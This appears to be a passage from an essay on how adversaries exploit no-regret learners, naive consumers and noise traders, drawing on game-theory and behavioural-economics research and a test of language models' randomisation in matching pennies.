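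Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can take nearly everything from a buyer whose algorithm is mean-based, meaning that it almost always chooses whichever option has the best record so far. Common versions of the standard algorithms EXP3, Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader are mean-based.

In their example, a seller offers one item per round. Its value to the buyer varies at random and is 25 cents in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The buyer can bid $1 or nothing, and keeps a separate record for each of the three values. In the first 600 of 1,200 rounds, the seller gives the item away if the buyer bids $1. In the remaining 600, the seller charges $1 for it.

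| Value of the item to the buyer | First 600 rounds, free | Last 600 rounds, at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | bids and gains 25 cents each time | keeps bidding until round 800, then stops |
| 50 cents | bids and gains 50 cents each time | keeps bidding to the end |
| $1 | bids and gains $1 each time | keeps bidding to the end |

The free items give the $1 bid such a good record that the buyer keeps overpaying until its losses cancel its earlier gains. The seller collects $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 after that, when it buys half the time. The best fixed price would earn only $300.

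If the buyer has more bids to choose from and the seller times its prices carefully, the seller can collect nearly the full $600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The seller can set all its prices in advance without predicting any individual bid, and it doesn't need to know how often the buyer has each value or which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses.

The trick depends on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it. Even if the buyer never overbids, the seller can profit by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it. In the same example, the seller could refuse bids below 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and accept 25 cents after that. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps paying 50 cents to the end, because that bid has the better record. The seller earns $350.

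Unlike losses to a money pump, these losses are limited. A no-regret buyer can't end up much worse off than if it had never bid, so the seller takes the buyer's gains from trade but not its savings. In the first example, the buyer still gains $150.

Braverman and colleagues also describe a bidding algorithm that resists exploitation by the seller. For each value the item can have, it compares its earnings with what the best single bid would have earned, and with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when the item is worth less. A buyer using it would notice that when the item is worth 50 cents, it does better to stop at round 800, as it does when the item is worth 25 cents. The seller then can't earn more than the best fixed price would bring in, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. This holds even if the seller knows the algorithm and the probability of each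 bid before setting the terms.

### Moving faster than the learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends this work from sales to games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the average amount the adversary would earn per round if it announced a fixed strategy and the learner chose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an adversary that knows the learner's payoffs can earn about this much against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more options, it can sometimes earn much more. The game below is adapted from an example in the paper, and each cell gives the adversary's payoff and then the learner's.

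| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays Top | $0, 1 cent | −$2, −$1 | −$2, $0 |
| Adversary plays Bottom | $0, −$1 | −$2, $1 | $2, $0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. But suppose the adversary plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner soon settles on Left, which has a total of $5 halfway through. Five rounds of Bottom reduce that to zero. The best reply to Bottom is Middle, but Middle has a total of about −$500 from the first half and takes the whole second half to recover. Right has a total of zero, so the learner plays Right almost to the end, and the adversary makes nearly $1,000.

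The adversary wins because it changes faster than the learner. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) also attributes an adversary's extra profit in zero-sum games to the learner's inertia.

The learner in this example has almost no regret, since always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned it about zero. But it does have swap regret, which compares the options separately for each set of rounds in which the learner made the same choice. Playing Middle in the rounds when it played Right would have earned it about $495 more. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an adversary can't earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two options, or whose payoffs and the adversary's always add up to the same total.

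*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, then in some game an adversary can earn at least R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret is therefore both sufficient and necessary for this kind of safety, but it has weaknesses in practice:

- The protection can take a very long time to arrive, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).
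- An adversary can manipulate two such learners together. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), both learners try to match the adversary's choice, and the adversary profits when they differ from each other.
- A learner with a budget can't guarantee low swap regret at all, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026). This is awkward for agents that rely on a spending limit to contain their losses.

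### When the adversary doesn't know the algorithm

The adversary in the three-option game knew the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an adversary that doesn't. It constructs two games in which the adversary's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever strategy the adversary adopts, a learner using some no-regret algorithm will keep it well below the Stackelberg value in one of the two games, however long they play.

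This shows that hidden preferences can protect a learner, but only if its algorithm suits the adversary's particular strategy and hides what the learner wants while keeping its regret low. Few people choose software by these criteria. Zhang and colleagues also show that the adversary can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. In one example, the learner has two options and always adjusts its behaviour in a direction that improves its payoff. The adversary spends a vanishing share of the rounds working out the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for its own errors.

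Other results confirm that the adversary often needs to know only the type of algorithm. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, designed an auction that takes the full expected value from several buyers, given only that their algorithms are mean-based. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers learners that adapt faster because they keep their regret low within every stretch of a certain length. It gives a method that earns the adversary at least as much as a standard type of equilibrium would, whichever such algorithm the learner uses.

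Uncertainty can reduce an adversary's advantage. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) reports earlier work by Guruganesh and colleagues in which an employer exploits a worker's learning algorithm but may gain less when it doesn't know when the relationship will end. Computation is another obstacle. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), finding the best long-run strategy against a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general, even for an adversary that knows the learner's payoffs. Still, an agent that runs a standard algorithm shouldn't count on secrecy. The seller with the free items didn't need the best strategy to earn a third more than the best fixed price would have.

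### Randomising on purpose

In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin is completely unpredictable but still coherent. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, meaning a plan to choose at random with set probabilities. The player wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does, and could announce the probabilities in advance without reducing that average, as long as the opponent must choose before the coin lands. If the opponent is also tossing a coin, heads and tails are equally good, and an agent can settle a tie however it likes without breaking any rule of rational choice.

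The owner of the red mug also randomised, but one of its options was worse. Half the time it paid $1 for a mug no better than its own, when it could have always refused and lost nothing. Announcing its probabilities would only have helped the adversary choose a fee.

The agent with the wrong ticket prices looks more like the coin tosser. When h is one half, an adversary that must commit first earns nothing from either, and one that can look first beats both. But the pricing agent could avoid being exploited by quoting the right price every time, while a player of matching pennies has no safe fixed choice. To tell deliberate mixing from noisy incoherence, it therefore helps to ask whether some fixed choice would do at least as well, even against an opponent who knew it in advance.

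The right probabilities aren't always equal, and they can be surprising. Foster's main experiment used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one variant, with Row's prize listed first, the prizes were:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Row plays Top half the time despite the tempting $80, because that makes Left and Right worth $15 each to Column. Column plays Left only one time in eight, and Row earns $18.75 on average.

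When Row's top prize was this large relative to the others, all six language models, after reasoning about the game, chose Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96 per cent of people also chose Top. A Column player who expected this would always play Right. Column would then earn nearly $20 and Row only about $10.

Many of the models worked out the equilibrium but did not play it. One wrote that in equilibrium it would be tossing a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Foster then offered the models a random number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most decisions, and an opponent that had studied their choices gained no detectable advantage. Against the other four, such an opponent still earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than it would have in equilibrium. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98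 per cent of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7 per cent when one prize was larger than the rest.

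## Offers that make agents reveal their own inconsistencies

An adversary that studies one agent at a time has to recover the cost of its research from that agent. A company with thousands of customers can instead make them all the same offer and see who accepts. It doesn't need a model of any individual, but it does need to know a kind of mistake people make and roughly how many make it.

### A menu for people who misjudge themselves

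Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, describe visitors to a casino who plan to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6 for the experience. After one game, their tastes change, and they will pay up to $5 for each of ten more. Some visitors foresee this and others don't. The casino can't tell them apart, so it offers everyone a choice:

- $6 per game
- the first game free, and ten more for $49.99

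Naive visitors expect to stop after one game, so they choose the free one. They then find that ten more games are worth $50 to them, and they pay the $49.99. Visitors who know themselves better foresee the $49.99 bill, so they choose the first option. They play once for $6 and stop, because a second game is worth only $5 to them.

Both groups' preferences shift in the same way, but only the naive visitors lose from the shift. They pay $49.99 for something worth $6 by the preferences they had on arrival. The casino earns as much as it would if it had known from the start which visitors were naive.

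Most people are less certain about their future tastes. In another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, with its units converted to dollars, customers see no value in an insurance policy today. Once they have one, they will worry about the things it covers and be willing to pay up to $100 to keep it. The insurer knows this, and providing the cover costs it nothing. Each customer thinks there is some chance b that their tastes won't change and they will cancel. Values of b are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population.

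The insurer sends a cheque for G dollars to anyone who starts a free trial. Customers who cancel may keep the cheque, and those who stay pay $100. A customer therefore expects to gain G with probability b and to lose 100 − G with probability 1 − b. They sign up if b is at least 1 − G/100, so a share G/100 of customers sign up. All of them then keep the policy, and the insurer's profit per customer approached is

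(G/100)(100 − G).

| Cheque | Customers who sign up | Profit from each | Profit per customer approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | $90 | $9 |
| $30 | 30% | $70 | $21 |
| $50 | 50% | $50 | $25 |
| $70 | 70% | $30 | $21 |
| $90 | 90% | $10 | $9 |

The insurer earns the most with a $50 cheque, but a cheque $20 larger or smaller still earns it 84 per cent of the maximum. Credit card companies have used a similar design, sending a cheque to clients who accept a free trial of a card protection plan.

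The insurer has to know which way tastes will change, but it can know less about how many customers are naive. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that whether a seller should include an exploitative contract depends only on its costs and on how tastes change. The distribution of naivety affects the best terms. This result assumes that every customer's tastes change and that every degree of naivety occurs in the population.

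The profit comes only from customers' mistakes about themselves. If each customer's b were correct, only people with at least an even chance of cancelling would sign up for a $50 cheque, so the insurer would pay out $50 at least as often as it earned $50 and would at best break even. Eliaz and Spiegler show that, in general, exploitation disappears if the seller and the customers agree about the chances. Customers whose preferences will change are safe from this kind of menu if they estimate the change correctly.

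Evidence from credit cards fits the model. The economist Lawrence Ausubel compared two offers with the same long-run interest rate. One had an introductory rate of 4.9 per cent for six months, and the other 6.9 per cent for nine months. Significantly more people accepted the first, but their later borrowing showed that most would have been better off with the second. They seem to have underestimated how much they would still owe after six months.

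Even a small mistake may be exploitable. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, customers who are only slightly naive avoid exploitation because they choose the contract that protects them from their later tastes. But *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* uses a different model of naivety, in which a borrower who misjudges her future impatience even slightly chooses a contract under which she delays part of the repayment and pays a penalty for it. The paper also finds that banning such abrupt penalties can make borrowers better off.

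### Fees that buyers overlook

A seller can also use a single price list to sort customers after they buy. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) describes a hypothetical hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but they later spend $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the price of the room down to $80.

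A rival might try to win these guests by advertising a $100 room with free extras and warning them about the other hotel's charges. But a guest who understands the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone. If the inconvenience is equivalent to paying $10 more, the stay costs them $90, which is better than the rival's $100. The guests therefore use what they learned from the rival's advertising to take advantage of its competitor, and none of them switch.

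Laibson works through a version in which only some customers overlook the fees. If a share m of hotel guests do, the hotel breaks even with a room price of 100 − 20m dollars. An informed guest stays with this hotel if the discount of 20m is larger than the $10 of inconvenience. In general, a rival gains nothing by exposing a fee if

cost of avoiding the fee < share of customers who overlook it × fee.

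| Guests who overlook the extras | Room price | Naive guest pays | Informed guest's total cost | Would an informed guest prefer the $100 rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | no |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 | no |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | no |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | yes |

The hotel doesn't need to know which guests are naive, since they identify themselves by buying the extras. When 80 per cent of guests are naive, each of them pays $4 more than the room costs to provide, but competition forces the hotel to pass all of that on to the informed guests as a discount.

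Buyers can protect themselves without learning the fee. Gabaix and Laibson point out that a rational buyer would assume a hidden price is high. If all buyers did this, hiding a price would drive them away, so sellers would publish all their prices. Few real buyers seem to make this assumption. In one survey they cite, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Laibson calculated that cartridges for a $29.99 printer would cost $2,400 over four years at 500 pages a month.

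### Judging by a small sample

Naive casino visitors all make the same choice, as do hotel guests who overlook the extras. An adversary can also profit when choices vary randomly from person to person, provided it knows how people make them. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by observing somebody who already has one, and who buy if that person did well.

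Suppose a ticket costs $10 and pays $11 half the time. Half of the people who look for an earlier buyer will find a winner and buy a ticket. The seller pays out $5.50 per ticket on average and keeps $4.50, so it makes $2.25 per person who looks. The purchases would look random to an outsider, and the seller can't predict who will buy, because that depends on whom each person happens to observe. The same person might decide differently next week.

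The seller controls how often this noise works in its favour. If the ticket won 90 per cent of the time, nearly everyone would buy, but the seller would make only 9 cents per person offered one. If it won 10 per cent of the time, the seller would keep an average of $8.90 per ticket sold, but few people would buy, so it would make 89 cents per person offered one. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can also occur through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value.

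Companies can use the same weakness to compete for customers. In *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler (2005) considers banks that offer many services. Customers can't evaluate them all, so they check one service at random, choose the bank with the best terms for it, and then use that bank's other services too. Suppose each service creates $1 of value to divide between bank and customer. At two banks, the customer's share varies by service and is spread evenly between nothing and $1. A third bank is deciding what to offer.

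If the firm gives customers 50 cents on every service, it beats both rivals a quarter of the time. It keeps the other 50 cents, so it makes 12.5 cents for each customer in the market. If it instead gives the full $1 on half of its services and nothing on the rest, it wins every customer who checks a generous one, which is half the market. It still keeps 50 cents on average, so its profit doubles to 25 cents, while its customers are no better off than before.

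Spiegler finds that when all banks follow the same strategy in equilibrium, customers receive half the total value however many banks compete. Extra competitors only make the terms more uneven. Customers would sometimes do better to stay out of the market. Those with an alternative they know to be worth 70 cents end up about 20 cents worse off when many banks compete, because nearly everyone comes across at least one generous service.

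This strategy stops working on services that everybody checks, where the banks have to offer their best terms. A customer who will use only one service and checks it is also safe. Checking more may help only slowly. In *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2025), people learn more about an option the more often others choose it, so the share who choose the worse of two options falls extremely slowly as samples grow.

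Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose between three options by random sampling usually produce a consistent order, although they have no underlying preference relation. A search for cyclic preferences would therefore miss many of these people, as it often missed the agent that tossed a coin between goods.

### Shipping charges on eBay

Hossain and Morgan, in *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, tested whether real buyers overlook part of a price. They sold four copies each of ten music CDs and ten Xbox games in 80 auctions. For each title, they ran pairs of auctions with the same minimum total price but a different split between the opening bid and the shipping charge. The two auctions in a pair ended a day apart, and a coin toss decided which came first. Bidders who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids to offset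 higher shipping, so the split wouldn't have affected the seller's revenue.

| Goods | Lower shipping (opening bid + shipping) | Higher shipping (opening bid + shipping) | Pairs in which higher shipping earned more | Change in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | $4 + $0 | $0.01 + $3.99 | 9 of 10 | +$2.60 |
| Xbox games | $4 + $0 | $0.01 + $3.99 | 7 of 10 | +$0.71 |
| CDs | $6 + $2 | $2 + $6 | 4 of 8 | −$0.37 |
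| Xbox games | $6 + $2 | $2 + $6 | 10 of 10 | +$4.11 |

With the $4 minimum, the CDs brought in an average of $10.14 with paid shipping and $7.54 with free shipping. One CD with free shipping didn't sell, and excluding it narrows the gap to $1.79. The third row leaves out two titles that never sold. The exception in that row may have occurred because a $6 shipping charge looked too high for a CD, when $3 to $4 was normal on eBay. A later version of the paper, *Plus Shipping and Handling*, limits the finding to shipping charges that are not excessive.

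It is less clear why the higher charges worked. Some bidders may have ignored shipping, but that explains only part of the pattern across goods and prices. Auctions with low opening bids also attracted earlier bids. In 29 of 38 pairs, the auction that got its first bid sooner also earned more, so early interest may have drawn in other bidders. The seller can charge more for shipping without knowing which explanation is right.

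Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied whether buyers could easily see the shipping charge. According to Laibson's summary of their 76 iPod auctions, each extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and still raised it by 66 cents when the charge appeared at the top of the page. Brown and colleagues also found that changes in the number of bidders don't explain their results, which counts against early interest as the only explanation. *Consumer Behavior In Online Auctions* (2008) found the same mistake even among experienced bidders, so practice doesn't seem to eliminate it.

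Hossain and Morgan knew nothing about any individual bidder. They paid Amazon about $2,640 for the goods and took in about $1,890, so learning how bidders behave in general cost them roughly $750 plus postage and fees. A large seller could use the result in every later auction. Even with the higher shipping charges, the bidders usually paid less than Amazon's price. They lost money only compared with what they would have paid in the other auction.

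### What it is worth to know who is naive

The casino would gain nothing by learning which visitors were naive, because its menu already separates them perfectly. The insurer, however, would gain from knowing each customer's b, because it could send each of them the smallest cheque that would persuade them to sign up, which is 100(1 − b) dollars. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of cancelling needs only $10, and the insurer makes $90. Its average profit per customer would rise to $50, from the $25 it makes when it knows only the population.

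Sellers often have partial information about how a customer will behave. Laibson describes research by Ru and Schoar which found that US credit card issuers mailed less educated customers offers with lower introductory rates but much higher fees for paying late or going over the limit. An issuer can't tell from education whether a particular person will pay late, but can use it to offer different terms to different groups.

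Heidhues and Koszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study sellers that have outside information about who is naive. They find that a seller that knows a customer is naive becomes more willing to waste resources to exploit the customer's mistakes. In their main example, lenders lend more than is good for society because naive borrowers will pay interest they didn't expect. Better information about borrowers can make this worse, even if lenders compete.

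But naive customers sometimes gain when firms can identify them. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* also covers markets in which the waste occurs only in trades with sophisticated customers. In these markets, perfect information about who is naive produces the best result for society as a whole. The hotel is an example. When 80 per cent of guests overlook the extras, naive guests pay $104 and informed guests bear a total cost of $94, including $10 of inconvenience. If competing hotels could tell them apart, they would charge naive guests $80 plus $20 in extras and informed guests $100 with the extras included. Naive guests would save $4 and informed guests would lose $6, but nobody would go to any trouble to avoid a fee.

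### When errors have nothing in common

Errors that average to zero don't protect a population, just as they didn't protect Peter from a friend who could decline to trade. Suppose every insurance customer has a 50 per cent chance of cancelling, while their beliefs about that chance still range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so their average belief is correct. If the insurer offers a $25 cheque, only the quarter who are at least 75 per cent sure they will cancel sign up. Half of them do cancel, which costs the insurer $25 each, and the other half stay and bring in $75 each. The insurer makes an average of $25 per signature, or $6.25 per customer approached. Customers who underestimate their chance of cancelling turn the offer down, so their errors don't offset the losses of those who sign up.

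A population is harder to exploit when its members make different errors. If one customer in a thousand misjudges insurance, another misjudges gambling and a third overlooks parking fees, an offer aimed at any one of these errors will work on very few people. People who don't make that error may also accept the offer for good reasons. If only one in a thousand of those who took the insurer's $50 cheque kept the policy, the insurer would lose $49.90 per signature and would have to cut the cheque to 10 cents to break even. Similarly, once fewer than half of the guests overlook the hotel's extras, a rival can win over the informed guests by disclosing the charges.

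This protection is weaker against offers that cost the seller nothing when they fail. For example, a seller who raises the shipping charge and lowers the opening bid gives nothing away to careful bidders. An online seller could show the same customers hundreds of such offers, each aimed at a different rare mistake, and keep the ones that made money. The only limits would be the effort of thinking up offers and the number that customers were willing to look at.

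Judging a particular agent therefore requires knowing which other agents make decisions the same way, as well as how random its own choices look. For software, those agents may be every copy of the same program. If each copy decides whether to buy the $10 lottery ticket by reading one randomly chosen customer's review, nobody can predict which copies will buy, but the seller still makes an average of $2.25 from each.

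## What exploitation costs the adversary

A seller that offers lottery tickets to thousands of unpredictable buyers can rely on its good and bad luck to average out, but an adversary that bets against the mistakes of a whole financial market can't, because those mistakes may all get worse at the same time. The adversary can then lose money even if it is right about what an asset is worth.

### Betting against a market's mood

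Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that investors with mistaken ideas about prices buy high and sell low, lose their money to better-informed traders, and so stop affecting prices. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) presents a model in which this need not happen. Its noise traders act on worthless information as if it gave them an edge. The arbitrageurs know exactly how mistaken the noise traders are today, but not how mistaken they will be tomorrow.

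The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend r forever. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for $1 at any time. The risky asset exists in a fixed quantity of one unit per investor, so its price depends on demand. Investors buy assets when young and must sell them to the next generation when old. A share µ of them are noise traders. Each generation of noise traders overestimates the next price by an amount ρ, which comes from a bell curve with mean ρ* and standard deviation σ. (If ρ is negative, they underestimate it.)

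An arbitrageur buys this many units of the risky asset:

expected gain per unit / (2γ × variance of the next price).

The gain is relative to the safe asset, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. If the next price were certain, arbitrageurs would bet without limit against any mispricing. But the next price depends on the next generation's mood, so they hold back. The price is then

1 + µ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + µρ*/r − 2γµ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²].

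The second term is the effect of today's mood, and the third is the effect of the noise traders' average optimism. The last term is the discount that investors demand because the mood may change, which is the asset's only risk.

A numerical example, newly calculated from these formulas, shows how noise traders can earn more than arbitrageurs. Suppose the dividend is $1 per generation, half of all investors are noise traders, and γ is 50. The noise traders overestimate the next price by 20 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The risky asset then sells for an average of 85 cents, although it pays the same dividends as an asset worth $1. Each unit earns 15 cents more than the same money would in the safe asset. Noise traders hold an average of 1.4 units each, while arbitrageurs hold 0.6.

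The extra 0.8 units would bring each noise trader another 12 cents. But noise traders buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high, and this bad timing costs them 8 cents. They still earn 4 cents more than the arbitrageurs.

| Noise traders' average error | Earnings compared with arbitrageurs | Payment that would make them equally well off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents too low | −36 cents | 16 cents |
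| none | −8 cents | 8 cents |
| 10 cents too high | 0 | 10 cents |
| 20 cents too high | +4 cents | 16 cents |
| 40 cents too high | 0 | 40 cents |
| 60 cents too high | −20 cents | 80 cents |

The last column adjusts for risk. Arbitrageurs choose the best available balance of risk and return, so anyone who earns more must be taking more risk than the extra money is worth to them. By their own standards, the noise traders in the fourth row are 16 cents worse off than the arbitrageurs, even though they earn more. The arbitrageurs benefit from the noise traders' presence because they can buy the asset for less than it would otherwise cost. The people who held the asset when noise traders first appeared lost money because its price fell.

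### What the result depends on

Arbitrageurs in the model have to sell after one period. An investor who lived forever could sell the safe asset short for $1, buy the risky one for 85 cents, keep the difference, and use the risky asset's dividends to pay those owed on the safe one. De Long and colleagues conclude that noise traders deter arbitrage only when their moods last at least about as long as arbitrageurs can wait. They think real investors often have short horizons, for instance because pension funds regularly review their managers' performance.

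Unpredictability protects noise traders only if their mistakes are also widely shared. If they made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, an arbitrageur could bet a little against each and the risks would largely cancel out. This seriously limits how much unpredictability protects a single agent with odd beliefs of its own, because its mistakes are more like those about one small asset than like mistakes shared across the market.

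For noise traders to earn more than arbitrageurs, investors must also be very averse to risk. In the example, each investor would pay 12.5 cents to avoid a gamble with a standard deviation of 5 cents. If each would pay less than 10 cents, the noise traders would earn less than the arbitrageurs regardless of the noise traders' average error.

Mark Loewenstein and Gregory Willard challenged the model's assumptions in *The Limits of Investor Behavior* (2006). They found that it relies on unlimited borrowing and allows an asset with positive dividends to have a negative price, according to the Smith School of Business' *Limits of Investor behavior* (2007). With plausible borrowing limits and no negative prices, the mispricing disappears. This is a strong objection to the claim that mood alone can keep two identical assets at different prices forever. It is a weaker objection to the claim that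 an adversary who may have to sell early will bet less, because that claim requires neither assumption.

### Earning more without surviving

High average earnings don't guarantee that a trader will last. Suppose a trader repeatedly makes a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1.8 or by 0.4, with equal chances. Their average wealth grows by 10 per cent per bet, but one win and one loss together leave them with 72 per cent of what they had. If they start with $1 million, their average wealth after 100 bets is about $13.8 billion, but the median is about seven cents. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that noise traders could likewise be almost certain to end up poor, and that their model can't settle whether they are.

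In one version of the model, new investors copy successful ones. If newcomers look only at recent earnings, noise traders become more common whenever they make up more than a certain share of the market, 40 per cent in the example. Below that share, prices are so stable that arbitrageurs bet heavily and the noise traders lose. If newcomers also consider the risks that earlier investors took, noise traders dwindle whatever their initial share. These results change if dividends are uncertain, because even a few optimists can then earn more by holding more of an asset whose risk the market already pays people to bear.

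*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) gives more general conditions for survival in markets where people can trade freely on every possible event. Traders with worse forecasts eventually lose their whole share of consumption if the economy's total output has an upper limit, or if there is a limit to how strongly people dislike gambles over a fixed percentage of their consumption, however rich they become. Without either limit, traders with worse forecasts can survive. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan and colleagues, 2006) shows that irrational traders can still move prices even after their wealth has become negligible.

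An agent's survival is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, and its high returns are weak evidence that its beliefs are sound. The agent might be taking risks that haven't yet gone wrong.

### Running out of money before being proved right

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a German bond contract that sells for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. If the contracts are identical, an arbitrageur can buy in London, sell in Frankfurt and be certain of eventually making DM5,000. But the exchanges require deposits totaling DM6,500. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the arbitrageur must pay another DM5,000 immediately. An arbitrageur who can't find the money has to close the trade at a loss, even though anyone able to wait was certain to profit.

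Most arbitrageurs invest other people's money, which makes waiting harder. Their backers often don't understand the strategy and judge it by recent results. Shleifer and Vishny model this with an asset whose price is certain to return to its true value by the last of three periods. In their example, scaled up to a million shares worth $1 each, pessimistic noise traders depress the price, and arbitrageurs spend all their $200,000 on shares at 90 cents.

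If the pessimism deepens in the second period, the price falls to 76.4 cents. The arbitrageurs' shares are now worth about $169,700, and their backers withdraw another $6,100. The arbitrageurs have to sell roughly 7,900 shares just when each share is certain to gain 24 cents. If they could have restored their funds to $200,000, the price would have fallen only to 80 cents.

They can prepare for this by keeping some cash. In the example, they invest everything at the start only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, they invest about $174,000 and hold the rest in cash. An agent whose errors might get worse before they get better therefore faces less pressure from the beginning, even if no adversary ever has to sell.

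The backers can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or a bad arbitrageur, so it is reasonable for them to take their money out. Contracts that lock up the money would help the arbitrageur wait, but they would also trap backers with an incompetent one. The model avoids the features that Loewenstein and Willard criticised, since prices stay positive and the arbitrageurs' funds are limited. It gives a more convincing reason than general market moods for adversaries to leave a known error alone. However, it applies only to adversaries who could run out of money, because a trader with ample funds of its own would welcome the lower price.

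### When the weakness may be a trap

To exploit a supposed weakness, a poker player has to abandon the strategy that was safe against everyone. An opponent who seems to fold too often invites the player to bluff more, and can then punish the bluffs by calling. Noise traders in financial markets, by contrast, don't deliberately punish the people who bet against them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the size of the risk. Suppose an opponent seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with $1 at stake per round. Always playing paper earns 25 cents per round on average if that pattern is real, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win $1 every round. The table gives new calculations for less extreme choices.

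| Chances of rock, paper and scissors | Average profit if the model is right | Average loss against the best counter-attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 8.3 cents | 16.7 cents |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 16.7 cents | 33.3 cents |
| 0, 1, 0 | 25 cents | $1 |

The strategy in the third row earns two thirds of the maximum profit while exposing the player to one third of the maximum loss. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling developed a method for finding such compromises in poker. They assumed that the opponent would follow the model with probability p and would otherwise do whatever hurt the player most, and they calculated the best strategy under that assumption. In their experiments, strategies designed purely to beat one poker program did badly against others, while the compromises kept much of the profit with far less exposure to loss.

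In the example, the method recommends choosing all three moves equally often if p is below two thirds, using the strategy in the third row if p is between two thirds and eight ninths, and always playing paper if p is above eight ninths. An adversary that is 60 per cent sure of this weakness should therefore not try to exploit it, because the profit is too small to justify the risk of a counter-attack.

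Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked when a player can exploit an opponent safely, meaning that the player's average result over the whole match can't fall below what an equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed. Safe exploitation is impossible in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to choose all three moves equally often, and every move does equally well against it, so even an opponent who always plays rock loses nothing on average.

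A player can exploit an opponent without falling behind on average if the opponent makes mistakes that cost money even against an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts. For example, if the opponent forgets to move and forfeits $1, the player can then use the strategy in the third row for three rounds, risking 33.3 cents in each, and still not end up behind on average. The player can safely risk only money gained from gifts, because also risking money won by luck could bring the player below the guaranteed average.

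The owner of the red mug gives money away every time it pays for a swap, and it cannot counter-attack. An agent with predictable habits in a contest may be much better protected than one that makes unpredictable choices that leave it worse off.

### Coming back after a refusal

If the candidate can foresee every offer, Gustafsson's dean sells only one swap, unless the dean repeats each offer the candidate refuses. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* why repeating refused offers changes the result.

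Suppose there will be three offers, each to move one step around the circle for $1. The candidate will accept the last offer, because they prefer the next contract to the one they hold. At the second offer, they know they will accept the last one whatever they do now, so refusing leads to a contract one step further around the circle and accepting leads to one two steps further. They prefer the latter, so they accept. The same reasoning applies at the first offer, where refusing would leave them with contract B and $2 poorer, while accepting leaves them back at contract A and $3 poorer. They prefer A to B by more than a dollar, so they pay all three fees, knowing where they will end up.

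Rabinowicz proves that this works for any number of contracts and any number of laps, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse a preference. If the candidate believes the dean would persist, the dean never has to, because the candidate never refuses. A reputation for persistence is therefore worth money to an adversary. If the candidate doesn't believe it, the dean may have to come back, which an adversary that meets the agent only once can't do.

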